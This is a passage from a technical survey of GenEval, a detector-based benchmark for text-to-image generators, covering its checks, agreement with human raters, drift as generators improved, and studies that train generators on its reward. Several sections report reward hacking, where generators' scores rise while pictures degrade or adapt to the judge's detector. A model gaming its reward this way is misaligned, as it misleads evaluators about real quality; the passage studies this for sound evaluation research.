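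*DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022) added counting and position. They used a 3D simulator to render scenes with 15 of COCO's classes, one to four objects of a kind, and four spatial relations (above, below, left and right). They trained a separate DETR detector on these scenes for each skill. The detectors correctly judged 98.0% of the simulator's own test scenes. The image generators also had to train on the simulator's pictures before the test, so their scores measure what they could learn to draw in that style, which may differ from what they draw for ordinary users.

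An expert checked 50 pictures per generator for each skill. On counting, the detector accepted fewer pictures than the expert did for all three generators, and the widest gap was 54% for the detector and 64% for the expert. On spatial relations, the detector accepted 4% of Stable Diffusion's pictures and the expert accepted 16%.

Ghosh and colleagues dropped the simulator and the special training. They argued that detectors had become good enough to judge generated pictures without either.

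### Six kinds of prompt

GenEval has 553 prompts, divided into six tasks:

| Task | Prompts | Example of the pattern | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a bench | The object is present |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a book and a laptop | Both are present |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of three dogs | The number is exactly right |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle | The object has the colour |
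| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog above a bench | Both are present and placed correctly |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a red bicycle and a blue bench | Each object has its own colour |

A program fills in the patterns at random, so some prompts ask for things that rarely appear in real photographs, such as a blue cow. It also records what each prompt requires, for instance one object of class "bicycle" with the colour "red". GenEval therefore doesn't have to parse the prompt, which removes one source of error.

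The object names come from COCO's 80 classes, with a few changed to avoid ambiguity, such as "computer mouse" for "mouse". Counting prompts specify two, three or four objects. Colour prompts use ten basic colours and leave out grey, because grey objects often look nearly black or nearly white.

### Why counting needs a higher threshold

GenEval's detector is Mask2Former, trained on COCO photographs, with its default confidence threshold of 0.3 in every task except counting. The other five tasks set no upper limit on the number of objects, so a picture with three books and two laptops is marked correct for the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop".

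Counting requires an exact number, so extra boxes can cause errors. Suppose a picture shows three dogs close together. The detector returns a box for each dog, with confidences of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.94, but it also returns a box around two of the dogs together at 0.52 and one around a single head at 0.34. At a threshold of 0.3, the program counts five dogs and fails a correct picture. Raising the threshold to 0.9 gives the correct count of three, but a real dog half hidden behind another may score only 0.85 and be left out.

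Ghosh and colleagues chose 0.9 by comparing the program's verdicts with people's. Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave its usual proportion of passes at random. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 increased kappa on the counting task from 0.37 to 0.65. Non-maximal suppression, the usual way to delete overlapping boxes of the same class, didn't help.

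The 0.9 was therefore fitted to human labels. To check that the choice didn't depend on those particular pictures, they repeatedly picked the threshold on four-fifths of the labelled data and tested it on the rest. The best value was the same each time, and agreement on the held-out pictures was about 82%. But all the pictures came from the same three sources and were judged with the same detector, and another detector can need a very different threshold. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that builds on GenEval's prompt format, uses the newer detector RF-DETR with a threshold of 0.5 for counting and only 0.03 for presence.

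### Reading the colour

A COCO detector returns class names but not colours, so GenEval passes each relevant object to CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore. Before doing so, it crops the picture to the object's box and uses the object's outline to replace the background with grey.

CLIP compares this crop with short texts for each of the ten colours. For a bicycle and the colour red, the texts are "a photo of a red bicycle", "a photo of a red-colored bicycle" and "a photo of a red object". The program averages the three text vectors to get one vector t for each colour. With v as the vector of the crop, the answer is the colour c with the highest cosine similarity:

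colour = argmax_c cos(v, t_c)

How the picture is prepared for CLIP matters a lot when it contains two objects. In the attribute-binding task, CLIP's verdicts on the whole picture agreed with people's no better than chance (kappa 0.01). Cropping alone raised kappa to 0.33, greying out the background alone to 0.47, and both together to 0.49. In the single-colour task, where there is less to confuse CLIP, kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.45. Kappa between people was 0.65 for attribute binding and 0.55 for single colours, so people also disagree a good deal about colours.

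CLIP has to choose one of the ten colours even if none fits. Grey isn't among the options, so CLIP will label a grey bicycle as black, white or another listed colour, and the image could pass even if the prompt asked for a white bicycle.

### A red bicycle, from picture to verdict

Suppose a generator draws a picture for "a photo of a red bicycle", and Mask2Former detects a bicycle with confidence 0.96, a bench with 0.58 and a person with 0.22. The program discards the person because its score is below the 0.3 threshold. The bench stays in the list but has no effect, because the prompt's record doesn't mention benches. The bicycle meets the first requirement.

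The program now crops the picture to the bicycle's box, turns the background grey and gives the crop to CLIP. The picture passes if "red" has the highest similarity to the crop and fails if "orange" does, even by a tiny margin. Elfatairy and colleagues' benchmark later relaxed this rule by accepting any colour that scores almost as high as the winner. If the detector had found no bicycle, the program would have failed the picture without checking the colour.

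Each picture passes or fails with no partial credit, so a bicycle in the wrong colour fails. The program saves the verdict in a field called "correct" and, if the picture failed, an explanation in "reason", such as a missing object or a colour that differs from the request. Each generator produces four pictures per prompt, or 2,212 in all. A task's score is the share of its pictures that pass, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six task scores.

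The reasons GenEval reports can show how a generator fails. Ghosh and colleagues found that IF-XL, the highest-scoring generator they tested, tended to put the first object in a prompt on the left, whatever the prompt said. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was more likely than IF-XL to swap the colours of two objects. IF-XL and another generator, SD-XL, had almost the same CLIPScore (36.5 and 36.7), but their GenEval scores were 0.61 and 0.55. Most of that gap came from counting, where IF-XL scored 0.66 and SD-XL 0.39.

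### The 2023 human study

To test these verdicts, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations from paid workers, five for each of 1,200 pictures. The workers listed the objects they could see. They then answered questions about the number, colour, realism and position of the requested objects, and rated how well the picture fitted the prompt. The study cost $3,600.

GenEval agreed with people on 83% of the pictures and CLIPScore on 80%, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88%. On the 860 pictures where all five annotators gave the same verdict, GenEval's agreement rose to 91% and CLIPScore's to 87%. These figures imply that GenEval agreed with people on only about 64% of the other 340 pictures, and CLIPScore on about 62%. Some of those pictures must have been unclear to everyone, but the 340 make up more than a quarter of the sample.

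The results by task, in per cent, are less even than the averages:

| Task | GenEval | CLIPScore | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95.3 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Two objects | 79.9 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| Counting | 82.3 | 73.4 | 90.1 |
| Colours | 80.8 | 82.7 | 85.4 |
| Position | 82.3 | 68.2 | 79.7 |
| Attribute binding | 79.9 | 73.2 | 85.3 |

GenEval leads CLIPScore on counting, position and attribute binding. According to the paper's text, it also leads on the two-object task, but CLIPScore is three points ahead there in the detailed figures. The text gives the lead on counting as 22 points, which fits an older CLIP model that scored 60.4%. GenEval's lead over the paper's main CLIP baseline is 9 points.

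The two-object result is the most direct test of the detector, because the program checks only whether both objects are present. GenEval's verdicts differed from people's on a fifth of those pictures. Agreement was much higher on the single-object task, but nearly all the pictures in that task were correct. If people accept 99% of pictures and a judge accepts 96%, they will agree on about 95% by chance. GenEval's kappa on the single-object task was about 0.

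GenEval's 82% agreement with people on position also needs careful interpretation, because it passed only 3% to 13% of the position pictures from the three sources in the study. These figures imply that people accepted at most about a quarter of the pictures, so a judge that failed every picture would have agreed with people at least roughly three-quarters of the time.

#### How fair the comparison with CLIPScore was

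CLIPScore gives a number, so it needs a cut-off before it can be compared with a yes-or-no judgment. Ghosh and colleagues tuned this cut-off separately for each task, and they picked the one of four CLIP models that agreed best with their annotators. Both choices should favour CLIPScore, since they can't be made for new images without human labels. GenEval had some tuning too, in its counting threshold and its margin for position.

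Ghosh and colleagues can't have tuned for plain agreement, though, because one of the other CLIP models agreed with people on only 24.0% of the position pictures. Either passing every picture or failing every picture would match people's judgments at least half the time, so a cut-off chosen for agreement would score at least 50%. They may have tuned for kappa instead. CLIPScore's 68.2% on position is lower than the roughly 75% it would get by failing every picture, so GenEval's 14-point lead there probably overstates its advantage.

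#### A third of the pictures were not generated

Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL generated 400 each of the 1,200 pictures. The remaining 400 are existing pictures that a CLIP search retrieved from LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web. They served as a baseline, but they also count towards the 83%.

Many of the retrieved pictures are probably easier for the detector. Mask2Former learned from photographs, and a web search for an unlikely pair of objects often returns a picture that plainly lacks one of them. If GenEval had agreed with people on 90% of the retrieved pictures, its agreement on the generated ones would have been only about 80%. The published figures don't separate retrieved pictures from generated ones, and web pictures also include drawings, which are harder for the detector, so the true difference could be smaller, or agreement could even be higher on the generated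 pictures.

People scored all three sources higher than GenEval did. They gave the retrieved pictures a score of 0.42, Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 0.57 and IF-XL a score of 0.72, while GenEval gave them 0.35, 0.50 and 0.61. Both ranked the sources in the same order, but the gap between their scores was widest for IF-XL, the best generator. Generators have improved a great deal since then, and *RAISE* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.94. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 review 227 pictures that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them.

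### Objects with holes, overlapping objects and clip art

Ghosh and colleagues looked at pictures on which GenEval and people disagreed and found three recurring problems.

The outline of an object with holes, such as a bicycle, may include the gaps in the frame and between the spokes, so the program doesn't turn those areas grey. If a red bicycle stands on a lawn, the outlined area contains a good deal of green, and CLIP may label the bicycle "green". Correct pictures then fail, which lowers the scores for colours and attribute binding. The same red bicycle might also pass when the prompt asked for a green one.

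When objects of the same kind overlap, the detector may merge them into a single box and undercount. If it merges two of the three zebras in a picture, it counts two, so the program fails the picture if the prompt asked for three and passes it if the prompt asked for two. The high confidence threshold for counting adds to the undercounting, because partly hidden animals tend to get lower confidences.

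Clip art and other simple drawings look unlike the photographs in COCO, and the detector may not recognise the objects in them. All six tasks first check that the objects are present, so an image fails if the detector misses one. A generator that tends to produce drawings will therefore score lower than one that produces photographs, even if it follows the prompts equally well. Each prompt starts with "a photo of", which should reduce this problem. That wording also makes it reasonable to fault a drawing, but GenEval has no test for style and would report the object as missing.

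All three problems can make GenEval too strict, which fits the higher scores that people gave. A judge that uses a different detector can be slightly more lenient than people. Elfatairy and colleagues tested theirs on 600 generated pictures from their benchmark, which covers colours, materials and several kinds of relation, half of them negated ("a non-red cup"). Three people labelled each picture, and the judge agreed with the majority on 87.2% of the pictures. It wrongly passed 46 and wrongly failed 31.

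That leniency was greater for the individual positive requirements, such as the presence of an object. The judge correctly passed 95.6% of the requirements that the pictures met, but correctly failed only 65.5% of those they didn't. The presence threshold of 0.03 probably explains part of this leniency, because it accepts very weak evidence. The 87.2% may be slightly too high, because 140 of the 600 pictures were used to set the judge's geometric and colour rules.

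### What 80 classes leave untested

Ghosh and colleagues limited the prompts to COCO's classes because the best detectors of the time were trained on COCO. This gave them a reliable detector for every object in the prompts, but it means GenEval can't check for objects outside those classes. It can count the people in a picture, for example, but can't count their fingers or check for a lamp.

GenEval's only attributes are ten colours, so it doesn't test whether a table is wooden or a dog is wet. The prompts don't specify backgrounds either. Unrequested objects don't lower a generator's score unless they make the count wrong for a counting prompt.

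GenEval's largest gap is in relations. Only the 100 position prompts contain one, and it is always above, below, left of or right of. The program checks it by comparing the centres of the two boxes. The other 453 prompts correspond to scene graphs with no edges. No prompt describes an action or interaction, such as "riding", "holding" or "wearing", so GenEval scores do not measure how well a model depicts most of the predicates in Visual Genome or PSG.

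Ghosh and colleagues expected open-vocabulary detectors to remove the limit on object classes. Some later judges use them, with mixed results. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) checks edited pictures with the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO and reports 81.3% agreement with people. In one failure, an edit had correctly replaced a grey stone railing with a wooden fence. When prompted for both, the detector returned overlapping boxes for the railing and the fence, so the judge treated the railing as still present and marked the edit as wrong.

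Open-vocabulary detectors also miss objects. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to paint objects into street scenes, and the detectors overlooked some of them. Whether a detector found an object depended strongly on the object's position in the image and less on what the object was.

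## How GenEval's verdicts drifted as image generators improved

GenEval agreed with people on 83% of pictures in 2023, but those pictures came from two generators of that time and from the web. GenEval still uses the same detector and the same CLIP model, while the generators have changed a great deal. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared GenEval's scores with new human verdicts on eight generators and found that GenEval now scores the best ones far too low. They use the term benchmark drift for the growing gap between a fixed judge's scores and human scores as generators change.

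### The audit of December 2025

The audit covers four versions of Stable Diffusion (SD) and four newer generators: Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Each generator produced one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. Six of the eight are designed to work with prompt rewriting, in which a language model first expands the short prompt into a detailed paragraph. These six also produced a second set from rewritten prompts, bringing the total to 7,742 images. Three people annotated each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations.

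The annotators answered two yes-or-no questions: whether the picture matched the prompt, and whether the objects in it were well formed. Only the first answer counted towards the human score. The second question was meant to help annotators separate the two issues, so that a dog with two faces could still count as a dog. The majority decided each verdict, and all three annotators agreed on 85.1% of the pictures.

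The table gives the share of pictures that passed, in per cent. The gap is the human score minus the GenEval score.

| Generator | People | GenEval | Gap | People, rewritten | GenEval, rewritten | Gap, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | – | – | – |
| SD XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| SD 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
| SD 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
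| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

(Two of the published gaps differ by 0.1 from the scores beside them, presumably because of rounding.)

With the original prompts, the gap averages 11.9 points for the four newer generators and 3.4 for the four Stable Diffusion versions. With rewritten prompts, the newer generators average 11.7. The paper's text gives 11.0 for them, which matches neither average. With only 553 pictures per generator, chance could move a gap as large as Gemini's by three or four points in either direction, so the increase is real but the exact figures are rough.

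### A dining table that the detector calls a bench

Kamath and colleagues trace the drift to the COCO photographs that GenEval's detector was trained on. COCO usually shows dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. When SD 2.1 drew "a dining table", the detector found one with a confidence of 0.91. Bagel also drew a good dining table, but it looked different from the ones in COCO. The detector labelled it a bench with a confidence of 0.86, so GenEval failed the picture.

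In another example, Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird with a confidence of 0.43. Toothbrushes in COCO are mostly in bathrooms or in people's hands, while birds are often in the sky. GenEval's random pairings often put objects in places where they don't appear in COCO's photos.

Some of the gap comes from different rules. The audit's annotators could accept "above" if it held either in three-dimensional space or on the flat picture, and they could accept "left of" for a backpack that was also behind the sandwich. GenEval compares only two-dimensional bounding boxes and requires a margin between them. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a suitcase under a table, where the boxes overlap so much that GenEval would probably fail a correct picture.

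The gap can also grow without any change in how well the detector recognises objects. Suppose a judge always fails 15% of correct pictures and passes 15% of wrong ones. If a generator gets 45% of its pictures right, the judge passes 0.85 × 45 + 0.15 × 55 = 46.5%, 1.5 points too high. If a generator gets 93% right, the judge passes 0.85 × 93 + 0.15 × 7 = 80.1%, 12.9 points too low. The two kinds of error nearly cancel for the weaker generator, but the stronger one produces too few wrong pictures for mistaken passes to offset mistaken fails. This effect alone could produce gaps much like those of SD 2.1 and Qwen-Image.

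The look of the pictures must also matter, because generators with similar human scores have very different gaps. With rewritten prompts, people passed 95.3% of Flux.1-dev's pictures and 94.8% of Qwen-Image's, but the gaps were 15.7 and 7.6 points. Flux.1-dev is also the older of the two, so a generator's release date is only a rough guide to the size of its gap.

Rewriting the prompts may also have changed how the images look. The rewritten prompts often end by asking for a photographic style, which should suit a detector trained on photographs. According to Kamath and colleagues, SD 3 medium, SD 3.5 large and Flux.1-dev use a text encoder that cuts off many of these endings. Rewriting widened the gap by 1.3 to 5.6 points for these three generators, left it almost unchanged for Bagel, and narrowed it by more than three points each for Qwen-Image and Gemini. This pattern is consistent with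 the photographic style helping the detector, but six generators are too few to settle the matter.

### At least 72% of Gemini's failures are false alarms

A false alarm is a correct picture that GenEval marks as wrong. The audit's overall scores are enough to calculate the minimum share of GenEval's failures that are false alarms.

With the original prompts, GenEval failed 24.6% of Gemini's pictures and people failed 6.9%. Even if GenEval failed every picture that people failed, those would account for only 6.9 of the 24.6 points. People must have accepted the rest:

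(24.6 − 6.9) / 24.6 = 17.7 / 24.6 = 0.72

At least 72% of the Gemini pictures that GenEval failed were false alarms. In a set of 553 pictures, that is about 98 of 136. This estimate treats GenEval's score and the human score as plain shares of the same pictures, although GenEval averages six tasks of slightly different sizes. The true share could be higher, because GenEval may have passed some of the pictures that people rejected. If it passed all of them, all of its failures would be false alarms.

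The same calculation gives a minimum of 59% for Qwen-Image, 42% for Bagel, 27% for Flux.1-dev and 7% for SD XL. With rewritten prompts, Gemini's minimum rises to 82%. GenEval gives a reason for each failure, but a developer checking these reasons for Gemini would now spend most of their time on correct images.

The gap between two judges' overall scores is a lower bound on how often they disagree, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If GenEval wrongly fails ten pictures out of a hundred and wrongly passes twelve, its score is only two points too high, although it has misjudged 22. SD 2.1's small gap in the audit could hide such errors. In the 2023 study by Ghosh and colleagues, GenEval disagreed with people on 17% of a set of pictures that included some by SD 2.1.

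GenEval and people disagreed on at least 17.7% of Gemini's pictures. People judged 6.9% of the pictures wrong, so GenEval can't have wrongly passed more than that. Each wrong pass would have to be offset by one more correct picture that GenEval failed, so the disagreement could be at most 17.7 + 2 × 6.9 = 31.5%. GenEval therefore agreed with people on between 68.5% and 82.3% of the pictures, while passing every picture would have given 93.1% agreement.

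### Gemini falls from first place to third

GenEval marks some generators down more than others, so it ranks them incorrectly. With the original prompts, it puts Qwen-Image first with 81.4, Bagel second with 78.8 and Gemini third with 75.4. People put Gemini first with 93.1, followed by Qwen-Image with 92.4 and Bagel with 87.7.

Human raters put Gemini ahead of Qwen-Image by about four pictures out of 553, so it would be safer to call them equal. The difference between Gemini and Bagel is harder to dismiss, since people scored Gemini 5.4 points higher than Bagel, while GenEval scored it 3.4 points lower.

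Rewriting changes the rankings further. GenEval again ranks Qwen-Image first and Gemini fourth, just below SD 3.5 large, while people rank Gemini first and Qwen-Image fourth, although the four newer generators are now within two points of each other. Kamath and colleagues conclude that GenEval is saturated, meaning that its prompts have become so easy that they no longer separate the best generators. They also note that papers often present gains of 2 to 3 points on GenEval as progress. The gaps in the audit vary by more than that between generators, so such a gain could come entirely from a change in how well the pictures suit the detector.

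GenEval still distinguishes generators that differ widely in quality. GenEval and the annotators both rank SD 2.1 last and SD XL second to last, well below the newer generators.

### GPT-5.5 re-checks EPIC's rejected pictures

The newest generators in the audit date from 2025. *EPIC* provides a partial check on a later one, FLUX.2-Klein-9B. Its system draws a picture with that generator, checks it against the prompt, and edits or redraws it if the check fails. The system scored 90.0% on GenEval. Of the 227 pictures that GenEval failed, GPT-5.5 accepted 190 (83.7%) on review.

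GPT-5.5 accepted all 19 of the pictures that GenEval had failed in the single-object and two-object tasks, where a missing object is the only possible reason for failure. It also accepted 32 of 36 for position, 35 of 41 for counting and 75 of 90 for attribute binding. Its lowest rate was for single colours, at 29 of 41. For example, GPT-5.5 accepted a picture of a bat and a fork that GenEval had failed with the message "Baseball bat not found", and another that GenEval had failed because it classified the apple as pink when the prompt asked for a red one.

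If all of GPT-5.5's verdicts and all of GenEval's passes were right, about 98% of the pictures would be correct. But this is one model judging another, and GPT-5.5 may accept pictures too readily. Reviewing only the failures can also only raise a score, because it never finds wrong pictures that GenEval passed. *EPIC* warns that 83.7% is not the rate at which GenEval fails correct pictures in general. A fairer test would include pictures that GenEval had passed and some with known faults, and have people label a sample. Still, 83.7% is plausible, because it is close to the minimum of 82% that follows from the human verdicts on Gemini's pictures from rewritten prompts.

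The re-check is also relevant to comparing *EPIC* with other methods. On GenEval, *EPIC* scored lower than both *RAISE* (96.3%) and a simple method that generates 32 images and uses another model to pick the best (96.4%). On GenEval's successor, which uses harder prompts and a vision-language model as judge, *EPIC* led both by at least 19 points.

### Flow-GRPO: training a generator on GenEval's score

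Since 2025, researchers have also used GenEval's verdicts to train generators, so a high score may partly reflect that the generator has adapted to the judge.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. They started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and wrote new training prompts with GenEval's own scripts, leaving out any that matched a test prompt or only reversed the order of its objects. For each training prompt, the generator draws a group of pictures, and GenEval's detector and colour check supply a reward R for each one. The method then compares each picture with the rest of its group:

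A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes pictures with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. For counting, the reward is

R = 1 − |number detected − number requested| / number requested

Suppose the prompt asks for three dogs, and the detector counts 3, 2, 3 and 5 dogs in a group of four pictures. The rewards are 1, 0.67, 1 and 0.33, and the values of A are 0.90, −0.30, 0.90 and −1.51. If the last picture really shows three dogs and the detector added two false boxes, training will push the generator hardest away from a correct picture. One such mistake does little harm. But if the detector makes it whenever dogs stand close together, the generator can learn to draw dogs farther apart.

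The full training objective also subtracts a penalty from the reward:

R − β × D_KL(new generator ‖ original generator)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained generator's behaviour has moved from the original's, and β sets the size of the penalty. Liu and colleagues trained the generator with and without this penalty, then used five other models to rate the quality and appeal of pictures it made from DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. Higher scores are better in every row.

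| Measure | Original | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 |
| ImageReward (preference) | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| PickScore (preference) | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 |
| UnifiedReward (preference) | 3.33 | 2.94 | 3.51 |

The two trained generators have the same GenEval score, but one produces much worse pictures by every other measure. With the penalty, the two quality scores fell only slightly and the three preference scores rose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty slows training and that some prompts still lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the pictures get worse.

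#### What the rise from 0.63 to 0.95 shows

The rise shows that training made the generator produce many more pictures that GenEval passes. The generator can do this by drawing more correct pictures, by drawing correct pictures in a form that the detector recognises more easily (such as a dining table seen from above), or by drawing wrong pictures that the detector passes. Users want only the first of these, and the GenEval score doesn't show how much each contributes.

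In the audit, people accepted 93.1% of Gemini's pictures, but GenEval failed at least 19% of those, or 17.7% of the total. At that rate, a flawless generator with Gemini's style would score at most about 81%. A score of 95% therefore requires pictures that are correct and also suit the detector better than Gemini's do. Training on the detector isn't always necessary for this, since picking the best of 32 pictures raised FLUX.2-Klein-9B's score from 85.0% to 96.4%.

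Other tests suggest that a good part of the Flow-GRPO gain is real. When Liu and colleagues trained on 60 of COCO's object classes, the score on the other 20 rose from 0.64 to 0.90. When they trained on counts of two to four, the share of correct pictures for prompts asking for five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48. These tests show that the generator had not simply memorised objects or numbers, but they use the same kind of detector-based check as the training, so they would share its errors.

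T2I-CompBench++ is better evidence because it uses different prompts and its own judge models. The main trained generator's score for 2D spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, and its numeracy score rose from 0.593 to 0.675. Its score for texture, which GenEval doesn't test, fell slightly from 0.734 to 0.724, and its score for non-spatial relations hardly changed. The gains are mostly in the skills that the reward measured, as one would expect if the generator had really learned them.

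Scoring the trained generator again with GenEval adds much less. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 93.2%, against 64.4% for the original generator. Exaggerating the difference between the two generators when drawing each picture raised the score to 94.35%. These results confirm that the score is repeatable, but GenEval used the same detector as the training, so any picture drawn to suit that detector would pass again.

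Training on GenEval continued in 2026. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.87 after 400 hours of GPU time, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o. A three-point lead over another developer's generator is weak evidence of better prompt following when one of the two was trained on the judge and the judge's errors vary so much with style.

### What a detector's reward leaves unprotected

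A reward from a detector doesn't penalize a generator for losing qualities that the detector doesn't measure. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with a reward from Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary detector used in *EdiVal-Agent*. The detector's score rose steadily during training, while scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. The pictures became simpler, with the requested objects in the centre. Some had distorted tennis rackets or duplicated limbs, and in one a human body had merged with a bear's head.

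They then tested whether the detector could tell faulty pictures from clean ones. They collected 202 pairs, each with one clean picture and one visibly faulty picture for the same prompt. Grounding DINO scored the clean picture higher in 46 pairs and lower in 13, and gave both pictures the same score in the other 143. A bent tennis racket is still recognisable as a tennis racket, so the fault need not lower the score from a detector that only has to find one.

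On WISE, another benchmark, however, the generator trained with the detector's reward scored higher than the original for both realism (0.41 against 0.36) and consistency with the prompt (0.29 against 0.24). Adding a reward for pictures without visible faults raised realism to 0.56 and consistency to 0.32. It seems a detector's reward can help overall but still leave faults that a more complete reward would remove.

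One response is to train on scenes so simple that ordinary code can check them. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator to draw coloured circles, squares and triangles on a plain background. A program separates the colours with fixed thresholds, groups connected pixels into objects, identifies the shapes from their outlines and then checks the counts and positions. It contains no trained model whose biases the generator could learn, although its fixed thresholds can still cause it to misread a blurred shape. Training on these scenes raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on the paper's own test from 2.8% to 28.3%, and it also improved counting and position with natural prompts. The improvement on natural prompts is better evidence about the skills GenEval tests, because neither those prompts nor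 their judges were used in the training.

### Judges kept out of training

Other researchers in 2026 train with one judge and report scores from another. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) uses GenEval only for evaluation, along with GenEval's successor and visual inspection. It cites the audit's figures for Gemini and warns that a GenEval score below 0.95 does not prove that the images fall short by the same amount.

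*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses three judges to evaluate its training method. In training, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B points out an error in a picture, and the generator learns from the difference between a description with the error and one with the correction. The main judge is a smaller Qwen model, which might share the larger one's mistakes, so the researchers added InternVL3.5-38B, from a different family, and GenEval's detector. For the generator Qwen-Image-2512, the main judge's score rose from 33.9 to 45.3, InternVL's from 50.4 to 59.2 and GenEval's from 73.9 to 77.3.

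The three scores have different scales, and GenEval uses its own prompts, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. But all three rose, including those from judges that had no part in the training. Errors specific to the Qwen family can't easily explain this. GenEval can serve as this kind of check despite its drift, as long as the training hasn't changed the pictures' style in a way that affects the detector.

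Independent judges can still overlook the same flaw. In another experiment, the researchers told the training critic to add warm sunset light to every scene it described. With two rival training methods, between 82% and almost 100% of the pictures then had sunset light that no prompt had requested. Neither the main score nor GenEval penalises unrequested lighting, so the researchers could measure the effect only by having a model check the pictures specifically for sunsets.

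## Checking spatial relations from boxes and depth: VISOR and GenSpace

A program can check some spatial relations with simple arithmetic on a detector's boxes. GenEval does this for its position prompts, and several other judges work similarly. Unlike the networks that predict predicates, the arithmetic has no learned bias toward common scenes, so it treats a horse above a man the same as a man above a horse. But it depends entirely on the boxes, which describe a flat picture, and many relations depend on depth or on which way an object faces.

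### The centroid rule and GenEval's margin

Let (x_A, y_A) be the centre, or centroid, of the box around object A, and (x_B, y_B) the centre of the box around object B. In image coordinates, x increases to the right and y increases downwards. The basic rule is:

- A is left of B if x_A < x_B, and right of B if x_A > x_B.
- A is above B if y_A < y_B, and below B if y_A > y_B.

Nearly every pair therefore gets one horizontal and one vertical relation, even if the centres differ by a single pixel. Ghosh and colleagues noticed that people don't see overlapping or merged objects as offset from each other, so GenEval requires a minimum distance. If w and h are the widths and heights of the boxes, the conditions for "left of" and "above" become:

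x_A < x_B − c(w_A + w_B)

y_A < y_B − c(h_A + h_B)

"Right of" and "below" reverse the inequality and add the margin. Ghosh and colleagues set c to 0.1 because that value gave the best agreement with their annotators. Two boxes that just touch side by side have centres 0.5(w_A + w_B) apart, five times the margin, so boxes can overlap a good deal and still pass.

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a dog left of a bench". The detector returns a dog box from (60, 280) to (180, 400) and a bench box from (200, 240) to (480, 420). The dog's centre is (120, 340) and the bench's is (340, 330). The horizontal margin is a tenth of the combined widths, or 0.1 × (120 + 280) = 40. The dog's centre must therefore be left of x = 340 − 40 = 300. It is at x = 120, so the picture passes.

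The dog's centre is also 10 pixels lower than the bench's, so under the basic rule the picture would pass for the prompt "a dog below a bench". GenEval's vertical margin is 0.1 × (120 + 180) = 30 pixels, so GenEval would detect no vertical relation and fail the picture.

T2I-CompBench, another widely used benchmark, also compares box centres. *T2V-CompBench* (2024) applies a similar rule to video frames and counts A as left of B only if x_A < x_B and |x_A − x_B| > |y_A − y_B|. If a bird is 100 pixels to the left of a bench and 150 pixels higher, GenEval's formula can accept both "left of" and "above", but T2V-CompBench's rule accepts only "above".

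### VISOR and conditional accuracy

Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used the basic rule on a large scale before GenEval. Their score is called VISOR ("verifying spatial object relationships"). They wrote eight prompts for each of the 3,160 pairs of COCO's 80 classes, covering four relations and both orders of the objects. This gave 25,280 prompts, such as "an elephant to the right of a cat". Each generator produced four images per prompt, and the open-vocabulary detector OWL-ViT located the objects with a confidence threshold of 0.1. Using DETR, a detector trained on COCO, instead of OWL-ViT gave the same ranking of generators.

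The VISOR paper introduced a new score because existing ones hardly reacted to spatial relations. Reversing the relation in a prompt, for instance from "left" to "right", changed the average CLIPScore of the pictures by less than 0.002 for every generator.

VISOR consists of three main measures:

- Object accuracy (OA) is the share of pictures in which the detector finds both objects.
- VISOR is the share in which it finds both objects and the requested relation holds.
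- Conditional VISOR is P(relation correct | both objects present), the share of correct relations among the pictures with both objects.

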